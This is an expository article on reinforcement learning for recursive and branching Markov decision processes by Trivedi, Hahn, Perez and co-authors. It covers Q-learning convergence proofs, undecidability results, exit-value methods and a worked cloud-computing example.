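# Ashutosh Trivedi's work on reinforcement learning for recursive and branching decision processes

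## Models of tasks that call other tasks

Recursive reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error in environments where one task can call another, wait for it to finish and then resume. A task can also call itself, and calls can nest to any depth. Programs with recursive procedures behave this way, as do computing jobs that interrupt one another. Ashutosh Trivedi, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, developed learning algorithms for such environments with five co-authors: Mateo Perez and Fabio Somenzi, also of Boulder, Ernst Moritz Hahn of the University of Twente, and Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak of the University of Liverpool.

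The group published two papers on the subject. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), published at the computer-aided verification conference CAV, treats a population model in which each entity turns at random into a list of new ones. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, treats a more general model. The 2022 paper lists its authors alphabetically, as noted in a footnote, and the 2021 paper uses the same order. The bylines therefore don't show who did what, so the work is best read as joint.

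Reinforcement learning software normally represents an environment as a stream of states, actions, rewards and next states. If the environment has a stack of unfinished calls, someone must decide how to encode that stack in the state. In 2022 Hahn and colleagues described the resulting hand-made features and approximations as "cumbersome and error-prone", and said their opacity hinders scaling. Encoding the calls this way also hides the repeated structure from the learner, which then cannot generalise over it. In the 2021 paper, Hahn and colleagues also proposed learning good decisions from experience to avoid building a model of the environment first. To specify the probability that a computing job will be interrupted, for example, an engineer would need to know which server will run it, that server's usual load and the priorities of its other jobs.

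On the NeurIPS author checklist, Hahn and colleagues marked the question about harm to society as not applicable, calling the subject "too general for a meaningful discussion of societal impacts".

### Decision processes and Q-learning

These models build on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The 2021 paper minimises costs and the 2022 paper maximises rewards, but a cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

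Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the best policy without knowing the odds. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action: its current estimate of the total reward to come if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + λ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The discount factor λ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose the current entry is −6, the reward is −1, the best entry in the next state is −3, and λ is 1. The new estimate is then −1 + (−3) = −4, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves from −6 to −5.8. People call the method model-free because the update doesn't use the probabilities p.

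*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) restates a convergence theorem for finite tables. The entries converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify. The infinite sum lets the learner correct any bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero.

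Discounting with a factor λ below 1 multiplies a reward k steps in the future by λᵏ. Equivalently, the run stops with probability 1 − λ after every step, so it continues past k steps with probability λᵏ. At λ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps. The group's main results instead concern undiscounted totals, which can oscillate forever if a run never ends. The 2022 paper therefore assumes that every policy ends the run after a finite expected number of steps, and calls environments with this property "proper".

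Convergence guarantees that the estimates are right in the limit, but not how good they are after a million steps. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning limits the error after a finite number of samples. A value is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerated error ε and chance of failure δ, some bounded number of samples always suffices to estimate it to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the group's general PAC result, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then computes the value of the estimated model, without using Q-learning.

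### Recursive Markov decision processes

A recursive MDP is a finite collection of MDPs, called components, that can call one another or themselves. A component resembles a function in a program. It has ordinary states, one or more entries where it can start, and one or more exits where it can end. It can also contain boxes, each representing a call to a component. A box b has a call port (b, en) for every entry en of the component it calls and a return port (b, ex) for every exit ex. The choice of entry acts as the argument of the call, and the choice of exit acts as the return value. A component with two exits can therefore return one bit, while a component with one exit can signal only that it has finished.

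The full state of a run is the current position and a stack of the boxes whose calls are still pending. When the run reaches a call port (b, en), the box b goes on top of the stack and the run continues at entry en of the called component. When the run reaches an exit ex, it ends if the stack is empty. Otherwise, the top box b comes off the stack and the run continues from the return port (b, ex) in the component that made the call. At every other position, the component behaves like an ordinary MDP and the stack doesn't change. Calls and returns earn no reward.

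The running example in both papers is a cloud-computing job. In the 2022 version it has three components:

- T is the whole job. The agent can run it in one piece or divide it into three smaller tasks, which means passing through three boxes that each call S.
- S is one of the smaller tasks. On a fast server it may crash, and then S calls itself to start again. On a reliable server a task of higher priority may interrupt it, and then S calls H.
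- H handles an interrupt. The agent can upgrade its priority, in which case H ends at once through the exit that stands for 1. Otherwise a service routine runs, and with probability 0.3 a new interrupt breaks in. H then calls itself for the newcomer and, if that call returns 0, calls itself again to redo the routine.

H returns 1 if the agent upgrades its priority or if a call inside it returned 1, and otherwise 0.

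Suppose the agent divides the job, and an interrupt hits the first small task. The stack now holds two boxes, b1 in T and b4 in S. A second interrupt breaks into the first and adds b6, a box inside H. If the inner H ends through its 0 exit, b6 comes off the stack and the outer H goes on to its second call. If the inner H ends through its 1 exit, the outer H immediately leaves through its own 1 exit. The position inside H looks the same at both levels, and only the stack determines what happens after H finishes. The 2021 version has no return values. In that version, T becomes the list SSS, an interrupted S becomes H, and an interrupted H becomes HH, with the list of waiting tasks serving as the stack.

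Pending calls complicate discounting a little, because a run that stops early still has to unwind its stack. Hahn and colleagues solve this by giving every component an extra exit that leads, with no reward, to the extra exit of the component that called it. At each step the run enters this "exit lane" with probability 1 − λ. For single-exit models, they also describe a variant in which only the current component stops early. The caller can still make new calls, so the whole run is guaranteed to end only if the discount factor is small enough.

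Boxes and ports come from software verification. *Analysis of Recursive State Machines*, by Alur, Benedikt and colleagues, used them to model the control flow of programs with recursive procedures, without probabilities or rewards. Etessami and Yannakakis, who both worked on that paper, then added chance and a decision maker in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, which first appeared in 2005. They assumed that all the probabilities were known and asked how hard it is to compute the best achievable probability of ending at a chosen exit. *Recursive Stochastic Games with Positive Rewards* (Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, 2008) added rewards, but only for single-exit models and only strictly positive ones. Wojtczak and five co-authors wrote the later papers, which keep the model but no longer assume that the probabilities are known.

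### Why unlimited depth matters

If no component can call itself, directly or through others, the stack never holds more boxes than there are components, so only finitely many stacks are possible. Treating each combination of stack and position as a state gives an ordinary MDP, on which Q-learning has its usual guarantee. This kind of nesting, which defines a hierarchical MDP, shortens the description but cannot express anything that an ordinary MDP cannot.

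Recursion can make a model's description much shorter. Hahn and colleagues prove this with a chain of n components, adapting an older argument about state machines. In the first component, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and ends the component. In each later component, *a* triggers two successive calls to the previous component and then a reward of 1. Any other action leads to a dead end. The best total reward is 1 for the first component and twice the previous total plus 1 for each later one, giving 2ⁿ − 1 for the whole chain. The best policy is to choose *a* exactly 2ⁿ − 1 times in a row. A flat MDP needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 states to reproduce this, because nothing in the example is random and repeating *a* after returning to an earlier state would loop forever. Twenty components would require more than a million flat states, and thirty would require more than a billion.

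If a component can call itself, flattening never finishes. Etessami and Yannakakis describe replacing every box with a copy of the component it calls, then replacing the boxes inside the copies, and so on. This process yields an ordinary transition graph only in the limit, and that graph is infinite. In the cloud job, the probability of ten nested interrupts is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and every depth has a positive probability as long as the agent declines the upgrade.

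In general, a finite MDP cannot do the same job, as an example from Hahn and colleagues shows. A robot moves around a grid with a battery of unlimited capacity. Each unit of time at a charging station adds one unit of charge, each action uses one, and the robot must reach its target without running flat. A finite model with N states must represent at least two of any N + 1 charge levels by the same state. From that state, the same moves have the same outcome in the model, even when one battery would run flat and the other would not. In a recursive MDP, each unit of charge added is a call and each unit used is a return, so the height of the stack equals the charge.

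People can cap the call depth, as earlier work on designing molecules with grammars did. This makes the problem finite, but changes it if deeper calls matter. A flat table also stores the same component separately for every stack it can occur under, so the agent can't use what it learns about an interrupt at depth three when the same interrupt occurs at depth four.

### Hierarchy in the policy

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has used subroutines since the 1990s, but only in the policy. The environment is still an ordinary finite MDP. In the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh, an option is a small policy with its own starting and stopping conditions, and the agent can select it as if it were a single action. In Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, a programmer writes a partial program that leaves some choices open, and the learner fills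 them in. On a maze of about 3,600 states, ordinary Q-learning needed 9 million iterations to match the performance this method reached in 270,000. Parr and Russell let machines call other machines but rule out circular calls in a footnote.

Dietterich's MAXQ method splits a problem into an acyclic graph of subtasks. In his example, a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger, and both subtasks call a shared routine for driving to a given place. Execution also uses a stack here, but its depth is limited because the graph has no cycles. The method aims for what Dietterich calls recursive optimality, which means that each subtask's policy is the best possible given the policies of the subtasks below it. The term does not refer to tasks calling themselves. A recursively optimal policy can still be worse than the best policy for the whole problem. For example, a robot whose subtask is to leave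 a room will take the nearest door, even when the other door would make the full trip shorter.

The most closely related method puts no limit on the depth of calls. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls*, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (2019) let an agent in a maze repeatedly set any of 20 landmarks as a subgoal and push the old subgoal onto a stack. Allowing a stack made learning faster, although a limit of 100 did slightly worse than a limit of 4. The agent that could make no calls got the best final score, because detours through landmarks can lengthen a route. Ichisugi and colleagues note that optimal policies in general need no calls, and they found that a version without a stack also works, so the stack helps the agent learn but isn't necessary. In a recursive MDP, by contrast, the pending calls are part of the environment and determine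 where the run goes next under any policy. Hahn and colleagues regard the two kinds of recursion as complementary, since one could use a hierarchical method to search for a policy in a recursive MDP.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) puts the stack in a third place, the reward. A finite-state machine with a stack follows the run and gives rewards for patterns that no finite memory can check, such as properly nested brackets. The paper considers policies that see the whole stack and policies that see only its top k symbols. The second kind keeps the input to a fixed size but ignores the symbols further down. Hahn and colleagues (2022) instead got a fixed size by replacing the stack with exit values, a list of the future reward expected from each exit of the current component.

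## Proofs for calls that return no information

After a call to a single-exit component, the remaining work is the same whatever the agent did inside the call, so the total reward is the reward earned inside the call plus the reward earned later. Both papers use this fact to replace an unlimited stack with a finite table.

### Branching decision processes

A branching MDP describes a population of entities, each with one of finitely many types. The agent picks an entity of type q and an action a, and incurs a cost c(q, a). A random list of new entities then replaces the chosen one, with probabilities that depend only on q and a. The list can be empty or include entities of type q. The run ends when no entities remain. Entities never affect one another, which is reasonable for a population with room to grow, such as infections early in an epidemic. If the agent has no choices, the model is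 a branching Markov chain. Nineteenth-century mathematicians used the one-type version to explain why some aristocratic surnames died out.

A branching MDP can be turned into a single-exit recursive MDP by making each type a component. An action leads at random to one of several chains of boxes, with one box for each new entity, and every chain ends at the exit. When the agent always handles the first entity in the list and all its descendants before moving on, it finishes one call before starting the next. The entities still waiting are the work left in the pending calls. The translation also works in reverse. Each position in a recursive MDP becomes a type, an exit becomes the empty list, and a call port becomes two entities, the entry of the called component and the return port.

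Hahn and colleagues prove that the lowest expected cost of a list is the sum of the lowest expected costs of its members. The agent can follow the best policy for each entity in turn, and any cheaper way to handle the list would imply a cheaper way to handle one of its members. One number per type is therefore enough. These numbers satisfy a fixed-point equation:

x(q) = min over a of [ c(q, a) + Σ p(β | q, a) · ( x(β₁) + … + x(βₖ) ) ]

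The sum Σ runs over all lists β = β₁…βₖ that can replace q. The true costs are the smallest solution, and starting from a list of zeros and repeatedly applying the right-hand side approaches them. Any other solution differs only by having an infinite entry where the true cost is finite. Some optimal policy takes the same action for every entity of a given type, regardless of what else is waiting.

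The Q-learning update follows the same pattern. After paying c and seeing the new entities β₁…βₖ, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(q, a) ← (1 − α) Q(q, a) + α [ c + min Q(β₁, ·) + … + min Q(βₖ, ·) ]

Each minimum runs over the actions available to that entity. The target adds up the best values of all the offspring, which is the only real change from ordinary Q-learning.

### The cloud job with and without interruptions

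In the 2021 version of the cloud job, running T in one piece takes 8 hours. Dividing it takes 1 hour for splitting and merging, plus the time for the three S tasks. A reliable server finishes S in 1.6 hours. An unreliable server takes 1 hour per attempt and crashes 40% of the time, so its expected time x satisfies x = 1 + 0.4x, which gives about 1.667 hours. The best plan is to divide the job and use the reliable server, which takes 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 hours, compared with an expected 6 hours on the unreliable server.

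Now suppose that H interrupts the reliable server with probability 0.3. Each H adds 0.1 hours, and with probability 0.3 another H interrupts it, leaving two H tasks to run. The expected cost of H satisfies

x = 0.3(x + x) + 0.1

so x = 0.25 hours. The reliable server now takes 1.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.675 hours on average, slightly more than the unreliable server's 1.667, and the best choice flips. If the same probability p applies to interruptions of S and of H, the flip happens at p = 2/7, or about 29%.

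The expected time for H is 0.1/(1 − 2p) hours, which is 5 hours at p = 0.49 and infinite at p = 0.5, because each H then leads on average to one more H and the expected total keeps growing without limit. The best plan for T still takes only 6 hours, because the agent can avoid H by using the unreliable server.

The table for this job has five entries: two for T, two for S and one for H. Suppose the entry for H already has its true value of 0.25. If an interruption occurs, the target is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6, and otherwise it is 0.1. The average target is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the entry moves up and down but does not drift on average.

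### Why the standard convergence proof fails

The classic proof for Q-learning assumes a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards. Discounting makes the update a contraction, which means that if every entry is within some distance of its true value, every expected target is within a fixed fraction of that distance. Bounded rewards also keep the estimates within a fixed range, which in turn bounds the random noise in each update.

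Both parts of the argument fail with branching. If the entries for S are 0.1 hours too high, the target for dividing T is 0.3 hours too high, because it adds up three copies of S. The noise has no fixed limit either. Each interruption of H moves its entry from Q to Q + α(0.1 + Q), so during an unlucky run of interruptions the entry grows by a constant factor each time. Hahn and colleagues consider this a more serious obstacle than undiscounted rewards pose for Q-learning in a finite MDP, and they call it "quite surprising" that the method still works.

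### The 2021 convergence proof

The proof starts with chains, where each type has only one action. Let B(q, q′) be the expected number of entities of type q′ that replace one entity of type q, and let c be the list of costs. The expected target for the whole table is F(Q) = BQ + c, and the true costs c* satisfy c* = Bc* + c.

Suppose every entry starts at κ times its true value, with κ above 1. Then F(κc*) = κc* − (κ − 1)c. All costs are positive, so every expected target lies below the current entry, and the expected entries fall. They never fall below c*, because F maps any table above c* to one above c*. For H, B is 0.6 and c is 0.1. If the entry is 0.5, twice the true value, the expected target is 0.4, and with α = 0.1 the expected new entry is 0.49. If κ is below 1, the expected entries rise towards c* in the same way.

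The fall also has to continue all the way to c*. Hahn and colleagues use a linear program to show that the table's distance from its target is at least a fixed fraction μ of its distance from c*. For H this fraction is 0.4, so an update with α = 0.1 closes 4% of the expected gap. In general, step i multiplies the total expected gap by at most 1 − μ p_min αᵢ, where p_min is the smallest probability that the learner updates any given entry. The learning rates sum to infinity, so the product of these factors is zero.

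A squeeze argument extends the result to other starting tables. Every non-negative table lies between a table of zeros and some large multiple of c*. If two runs see the same random events, the table that starts higher stays higher at every later step. The expected entries therefore lie between those of the runs started from the two bounds, which both approach c*.

Averages over many runs can be right even if individual runs keep swinging, so the next step concerns single runs. It assumes, for contradiction, that some entries keep returning to levels below their true values. If the entry that is lowest relative to its true value is at a fraction κ of it, all other entries are at least κ times their true values. The expected target of the lowest entry is then at least κ times its true value plus (1 − κ) times its cost, which is higher than the entry itself. The proof then compares the sampled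 targets with those from a fixed, slightly lower table, whose noise is limited in size even if the estimates are unbounded. Learning rates with a finite sum of squares average this noise out, so the entry must rise above the level to which it was assumed to keep returning.

From this and the convergence of the averages, Hahn and colleagues conclude that the entries converge with probability 1. This does not follow as written, because a sequence could meet both conditions and still make upward jumps that become ever rarer but never stop. The conclusion still holds, because a general theorem by Borkar and Meyn, which the 2022 paper cites, allows noise that grows in proportion to the estimates and covers chains with finite costs.

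With several actions per type, the target contains a minimum and is no longer linear. Hahn and colleagues fix an optimal policy, build the chain that results from following it, and imagine running Q-learning on both models with the same random outcomes. For each new entity, the target in the decision model uses the action with the lowest entry, while the target in the chain uses the policy's action, so the entries in the decision model never exceed those in the chain. Since the chain's entries converge to c*, the decision model's entries cannot settle above c* or keep returning above it. The argument that bounds the entries from below still applies, because it relies only on higher entries producing higher targets.

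The last part covers infinite costs. The true costs depend only on the cost of each action and the expected numbers of offspring. For example, an entity that always leaves one successor has the same value as one that leaves twenty successors 5% of the time and none otherwise, as long as their action costs and the expected number of successors of each type match. Hahn and colleagues multiply the expected offspring numbers on the border between finite and infinite cost by a factor f just below 1. This makes the costs finite, and Q-learning converges to them. For H, the border is an interruption probability of 0.5, and the scaled cost is 0.1/(1 − f), which is 10 hours at f = 0.99 and 100 hours at f = 0.999. The entries in the original model eventually exceed the scaled cost for every f below 1, so they diverge to infinity, which is the correct answer.

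### The 2022 results for single-exit models

In 2022, Hahn and colleagues replaced costs with rewards of either sign and assumed that the model is proper. At a call port, the value satisfies

x(b, en) = x(en) + x(b, ex)

where x(en) is the value of the called component from its entry and x(b, ex) is the value from the return port. The value of an exit is 0. At every other position, the value is the best available sum of immediate reward and expected next value, as in an ordinary MDP.

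The 2022 cloud job becomes single-exit if the agent can't upgrade its priority. Each run of the interrupt routine then gives a reward of −0.01, so x(H) = −0.01 + 0.3 × 2x(H), and x(H) = −0.025. The agent receives 0.2 as compensation when an interruption of S ends. The reliable server is therefore worth −1.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.025) = −1.4475, compared with −1.667 for the fast server.

By Theorem 5, the optimal values are the only solution of these equations, and some optimal policy does not depend on the stack. Until the run reaches the current component's exit, the boxes lower in the stack have no effect on what happens. The component has only one exit and the run is certain to reach it, so the agent does best by maximising the reward inside the component.

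The uniqueness proof shows that no solution of the equations can be above or below the optimal values. Any solution defines a policy that earns exactly its values, so no solution can exceed the optimum. To rule out lower solutions, Hahn and colleagues fix an optimal policy, which turns the equations into x = Ax + b with a non-negative matrix A. The expected number of steps is finite, so the powers of A shrink to zero, and repeatedly applying the equation leads to the optimal values from any starting point. But the values could never rise from a lower solution, so no lower solution can exist.

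The algorithm needs a table with one entry for each position and action. When the agent enters a box, the target is the reward plus the best entry at the start of the called component plus the best entry at the return port. When the agent leaves a component, the target is just the reward, because the target at the box's entry already included the value of what comes next. All other positions use the ordinary update. By Theorem 6, the table converges to the optimal values if the learning rates meet the usual conditions and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues call it remarkable that a finite table can solve these problems exactly, without approximating the unbounded stack.

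Hahn and colleagues prove Theorem 6 in one sentence, by citing Theorem 5 and general results on stochastic approximation. Properness supplies the contraction that the 2021 setting lacks. The scaled error at a position is its error divided by the longest expected time that any policy can take from there. If K is the largest of these times, applying the equations multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/K. An error of 0.1 in S can still cause an error of 0.3 in T, but T also takes at least three times as long, so its scaled error is no larger.

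Theorem 7 concerns the group's PAC learner, which works from an estimated model. It requires that every policy still ends within a uniform expected time after any small change to the probabilities that adds no new transitions. If the probabilities are off by at most ε in total, the optimal values are off by at most

2εK²r_max

where K is an upper bound on the expected number of steps and r_max is the largest reward or cost in one step. One factor of K comes from the size of the values, which can reach K r_max. The other comes from the number of steps over which the error builds up. With K = 20, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 2 × 0.001 × 400 × 1 = 0.8, on values that could lie anywhere between −20 and 20. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the learner would need probabilities 80 times as accurate, and since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, about 6,400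 times as much data.

The learner can solve the estimated model in polynomial time with a linear program. The program finds the smallest numbers that are at least as large as the right-hand side of every value equation. This is why Hahn and colleagues call single-exit models efficiently PAC-learnable.

### Comparing the assumptions

The 2021 theorem requires a positive cost at every step, and the 2022 theorem requires the process to end under every policy. Each condition rules out equations with several finite solutions. Suppose an entity can wait for free or finish at a cost of 1. Its equation is x = min(x, 1), and every number from 0 to 1 solves it. Waiting forever costs nothing, so the true cost is 0, but a learner that starts with estimates of 0.7 for waiting and 1 for finishing would never change them.

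Each theorem covers cases that the other doesn't, as the cloud job shows. The 2021 theorem doesn't apply when an interruption brings the 0.2 compensation, because that is a negative cost. If interruptions have probability 0.5, choosing the reliable server leads to an infinite expected running time, so the 2022 theorem doesn't apply, even though the agent could choose the unreliable server. The 2021 theorem covers this case, and the agent learns to avoid the reliable server because its entry grows without limit.

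The 2021 theorem has a stricter condition on updates. At every step, the learner must choose the entry to update independently at random, and every entry must have at least probability p_min of being chosen. A learner with a simulator could do this by sampling any type and action. The paper's algorithm instead runs episodes from a fixed starting type and picks among the entities present. In the cloud job, its first update can only be to an entry for T, so it doesn't strictly meet the condition. The 2022 theorem requires only infinitely many visits to each state-action pair, which an agent can achieve by continuing to explore.

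### Speed of learning

Neither Theorem 6 nor its 2021 counterpart bounds the error after a given number of updates. Hahn and colleagues note that an existing bound on the speed of Q-learning in finite MDPs doesn't extend to branching decision processes. Theorem 7 does bound the error, but for a learner that doesn't use Q-learning.

Much sharper results are possible if every episode has a fixed length. Du and Chen (2022), in *Branching Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model based on shopping sites, where a page shows several categories and each click opens a list of subcategories. In each state the agent picks m actions at once, and each action triggers with some probability. If it triggers, it earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leads to a new state. Otherwise that branch ends. An episode is a tree with L layers, so it can contain exponentially many states.

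Du and Chen measured regret, which is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with always following the best policy. When the number of episodes n is at least mᴸ, their algorithm's regret is at most about L√(SNn), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and N is the number of available actions. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. They also proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case.

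These bounds require every trigger probability to be at most 1/m, so each state leads to at most one new state on average. An interruption probability of 0.5 puts H at the same threshold. At the threshold, the expected cost is infinite with unlimited depth, but the expected number of states is at most L with L layers. Above the threshold, Du and Chen proved that the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows exponentially with L. With m = 2 and trigger probabilities of up to 0.75, the factor in their lower bound is about 112 for 10 layers and about 6,600 for 20.

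## Proofs for calls that can return different results

If a component has several exits, the agent's actions inside it affect which exit the run reaches, and the work left in the pending calls can differ from exit to exit. The agent can then do better overall by giving up some reward inside the call to reach a better exit, and how much it should give up depends on the stack of pending calls.

### How the stack changes the best action

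The priority upgrade in the cloud job is an example. Upgrading costs 0.2 and cancels all pending reruns, because the result 1 passes up through every waiting H. Without an upgrade, H costs 0.025 on average, and so does each pending rerun. After a first interrupt, upgrading would cost 0.2 to save only 0.025. But if nested interrupts leave eight reruns pending, finishing the current H and the reruns would cost 9 × 0.025 = 0.225 on average, so upgrading is cheaper. With seven pending, both options cost 0.2, but waiting is better because the agent can still upgrade later.

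The best policy for this job upgrades once eight reruns are pending. Hahn and colleagues give "never upgrade" as the optimal policy, with an expected total reward of −5.3425. Their policy's expected total is only 0.000015 lower than the best, because only about one interruption of S in 1,500 leads to eight pending reruns.

In other models, a policy that ignores the stack can fail completely. Etessami and Yannakakis describe a component with two exits in which the agent can either call the component again or leave through exit 2. If the inner call returns through exit 1, the caller also leaves through exit 1, but if it returns through exit 2, a fair coin flip decides the caller's exit. The goal is for the outermost component to end through exit 1. An agent that makes n nested calls and then leaves succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, because it fails only if all n coin flips choose exit 2.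 A deterministic policy that ignores the stack must either always call, and never finish, or always leave, and finish through exit 2, so it succeeds with probability 0. No policy is optimal, because one more nested call always increases the probability of success.

### Why no algorithm can decide the threshold question

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper states that no algorithm can decide, for every proper recursive MDP and every threshold D, whether some policy has an expected total reward above D. This is true even when the algorithm is given all the probabilities.

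The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which have a finite set of states and read a word one letter at a time. Each letter a has a table of probabilities Tₐ(i, j) for moving from state i to state j. The acceptance probability of a word is the probability that the automaton is in its accepting state after the last letter. No algorithm can decide in general whether some word has an acceptance probability above 0.5. Rote shows in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* that this type of problem is undecidable even for a single automaton with 7 states and 5 letters, where only the starting distribution varies.

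Etessami and Yannakakis showed how a recursive MDP can simulate any such automaton. The MDP has a single component, with one exit for each state of the automaton and one box for each letter, and every box calls the component itself. At the entry, the agent either enters the box for some letter or chooses no more letters and leaves through the exit for the automaton's initial state. When the box for letter a returns through exit i, the component returns through exit j with probability Tₐ(i, j).

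The agent has to spell the word in reverse, because the last call is the first to return. To test the word ab, it enters the box for b, then the box for a inside that, and then leaves. The innermost component ends through exit 1, which represents the automaton's initial state. Returning from the box for a applies the probabilities for a, and then returning from the box for b applies those for b. Suppose state 2 is accepting and a leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose also that b leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 from state 2 and 0.2 from state 1. The outermost component then ends through exit 2 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is the automaton's acceptance probability for ab.

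The agent must choose the whole word on the way down, before it learns anything about the automaton's state, because the automaton's random moves all happen on the way up. Choosing words at random doesn't help, because an average of acceptance probabilities can't exceed all of them. With a reward of 1 for ending through the accepting exit, the best expected reward equals the highest acceptance probability of any word, or the limit that these probabilities approach if no word reaches it.

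This model isn't proper, because the agent could keep entering boxes forever. Hahn and colleagues therefore add the exit lane they also use for discounting, which the run enters with a fixed probability γ whenever the agent picks a letter. They cite *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) for the claim that the automaton question stays undecidable with such a leak. As written, this step fails. If the leak always leads to rejection, a word of n letters is accepted with probability at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. With γ = 0.05, no word of more than 13 letters can reach 0.5, so an algorithm could decide the question by checking every word of up to 13 letters.

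The theorem is still true, because Etessami and Yannakakis have another construction in which the leak favours neither outcome. At every entry, the run stops with probability 0.5. It then unwinds the stack through one of two lanes, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with equal probability. If P(w) is the acceptance probability of a word w with n letters, spelling that word has an expected reward of

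0.5 + (P(w) − 0.5) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

For ab, this is 0.5 + 0.12/8 = 0.515. For words of any length, the expected reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when P(w) does. The model is also proper. Hahn and colleagues note that the threshold question is also undecidable with discounting. In that case, small regular rewards can replace the two lanes if their discounted total over an endless run would be exactly 0.5.

### Replacing the stack with exit values

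The stack affects the future only through what happens after the current component ends. Hahn and colleagues therefore replace it with a list v of exit values, one for each exit of the current component. Each value is the total reward the agent can expect after leaving through that exit. If two stacks give the same exit values, the agent should act the same way under both.

Suppose a component offers two actions. Action A earns 2 and leads to exit 1, and action B earns 0 and leads to exit 2. With exit values (0, 3), A is worth 2 + 0 = 2 and B is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so B is better. With exit values (0, 1), A is still worth 2 but B is worth only 1, so A is better.

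Only the differences between exit values matter for this choice. One stack might give exit values of (5, 8) and another (105, 108). Subtracting the smaller value in each list from both of its entries gives (0, 3) both times, so B is the best action under either stack. With a single exit, the subtraction always leaves 0, so the stack has no effect on the best action in single-exit models.

The value x(v, q) of position q with exit values v follows three rules:

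- At an exit q, x(v, q) = v(q).
- At a call port (b, en), x(v, q) = x(v′, en). The new list v′ gives each exit ex of the called component the value of its return port, x(v, (b, ex)).
- Everywhere else, x(v, q) is the maximum over actions a of r(q, a) + Σ p(q′ | q, a) x(v, q′), as in an ordinary MDP.

In the coin example, suppose the outermost component's exits are worth 1 and 0. Exit 2 of a component one call down is worth 0.5, because a coin decides between 1 and 0. The exit values are (1, 0.5) after one call, (1, 0.75) after two and (1, 0.875) after three. There are always two exit values, but they can take infinitely many values. They therefore give the learner a fixed-length input but don't make the problem finite. No computable method could make it finite in general, because the threshold question is undecidable.

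Theorem 3 states that, for a run that starts with an empty stack, the equations with exit values give the same optimal value as the equations with the full stack. A policy that is optimal for the exit-value equations is also optimal for the original model.

Hahn and colleagues first prove that the full-stack equations have only one solution. The expected time to leave a component has the same upper limit whatever lies below it on the stack. The expected time for a run to end is therefore finite from any stack, and an argument like the one for single-exit models rules out a second solution. They then use a solution of the exit-value equations to construct one for the full-stack equations. Starting from an empty stack and exit values of 0, they follow each call, add its box to the stack and calculate the new exit values from the old ones. This gives every reachable combination of stack and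 position a value that satisfies the full-stack equations, so these values must match the only solution.

If every exit value changes by less than ε, the value of each position in the component also changes by less than ε, because every run through the component ends at one of those exits. A learner can therefore treat similar stacks similarly.

### The three updates of Recursive Q-learning

Recursive Q-learning keeps an entry Q(s, v, a) for each position s, list of exit values v and action a. A run starts with all exit values at 0. After each step, the learner moves one entry towards a target, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the target depends on the type of step:

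- An ordinary step has the usual target, r + max Q(s′, v, a′), with v unchanged.
- When the run enters a box, the learner looks up the best current entry at each of the box's return ports. It subtracts the smallest of these numbers, m, from all of them to get the new list v′. The target is r + max Q(s′, v′, a′) + m, where s′ is the start of the called component. The learner then saves v on a stack and continues with v′.
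- When the run leaves the called component through exit k, the target is r + v(k). The learner then takes the caller's exit values back off the stack.

Suppose a box calls the component with actions A and B, and the best entries at its return ports are 105 and 108. Then m = 105 and v′ = (0, 3). If the entries inside the component are already correct, the best one at its start is 3, so the target for a call without a reward is 3 + 105 = 108. If the agent takes B, the run leaves through exit 2, and the target for B is 0 + 3 = 3. A call elsewhere with return ports worth 5 and 8 uses and updates the same entries for A and B, so the agent can apply what it learns in one call to the other.

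The learner still needs its own stack to restore old exit values, and this stack can grow without limit during a run. The learner also needs information about when a call starts or ends and which return ports belong to each box. The method is model-free only in the sense that it doesn't use the transition probabilities.

### Where the algorithm converges

Theorem 4 guarantees that the table converges to the optimal values in proper multi-exit models where nothing is random. The learning rate must be 1, so that each target fully replaces the old entry, and the agent must visit all state-action pairs infinitely often. A run can never return to the same position with the same stack, because the agent could then repeat the loop forever. Correct values therefore spread backwards from the ends of the runs, with each step's value corrected at its next update once the values after it are correct.

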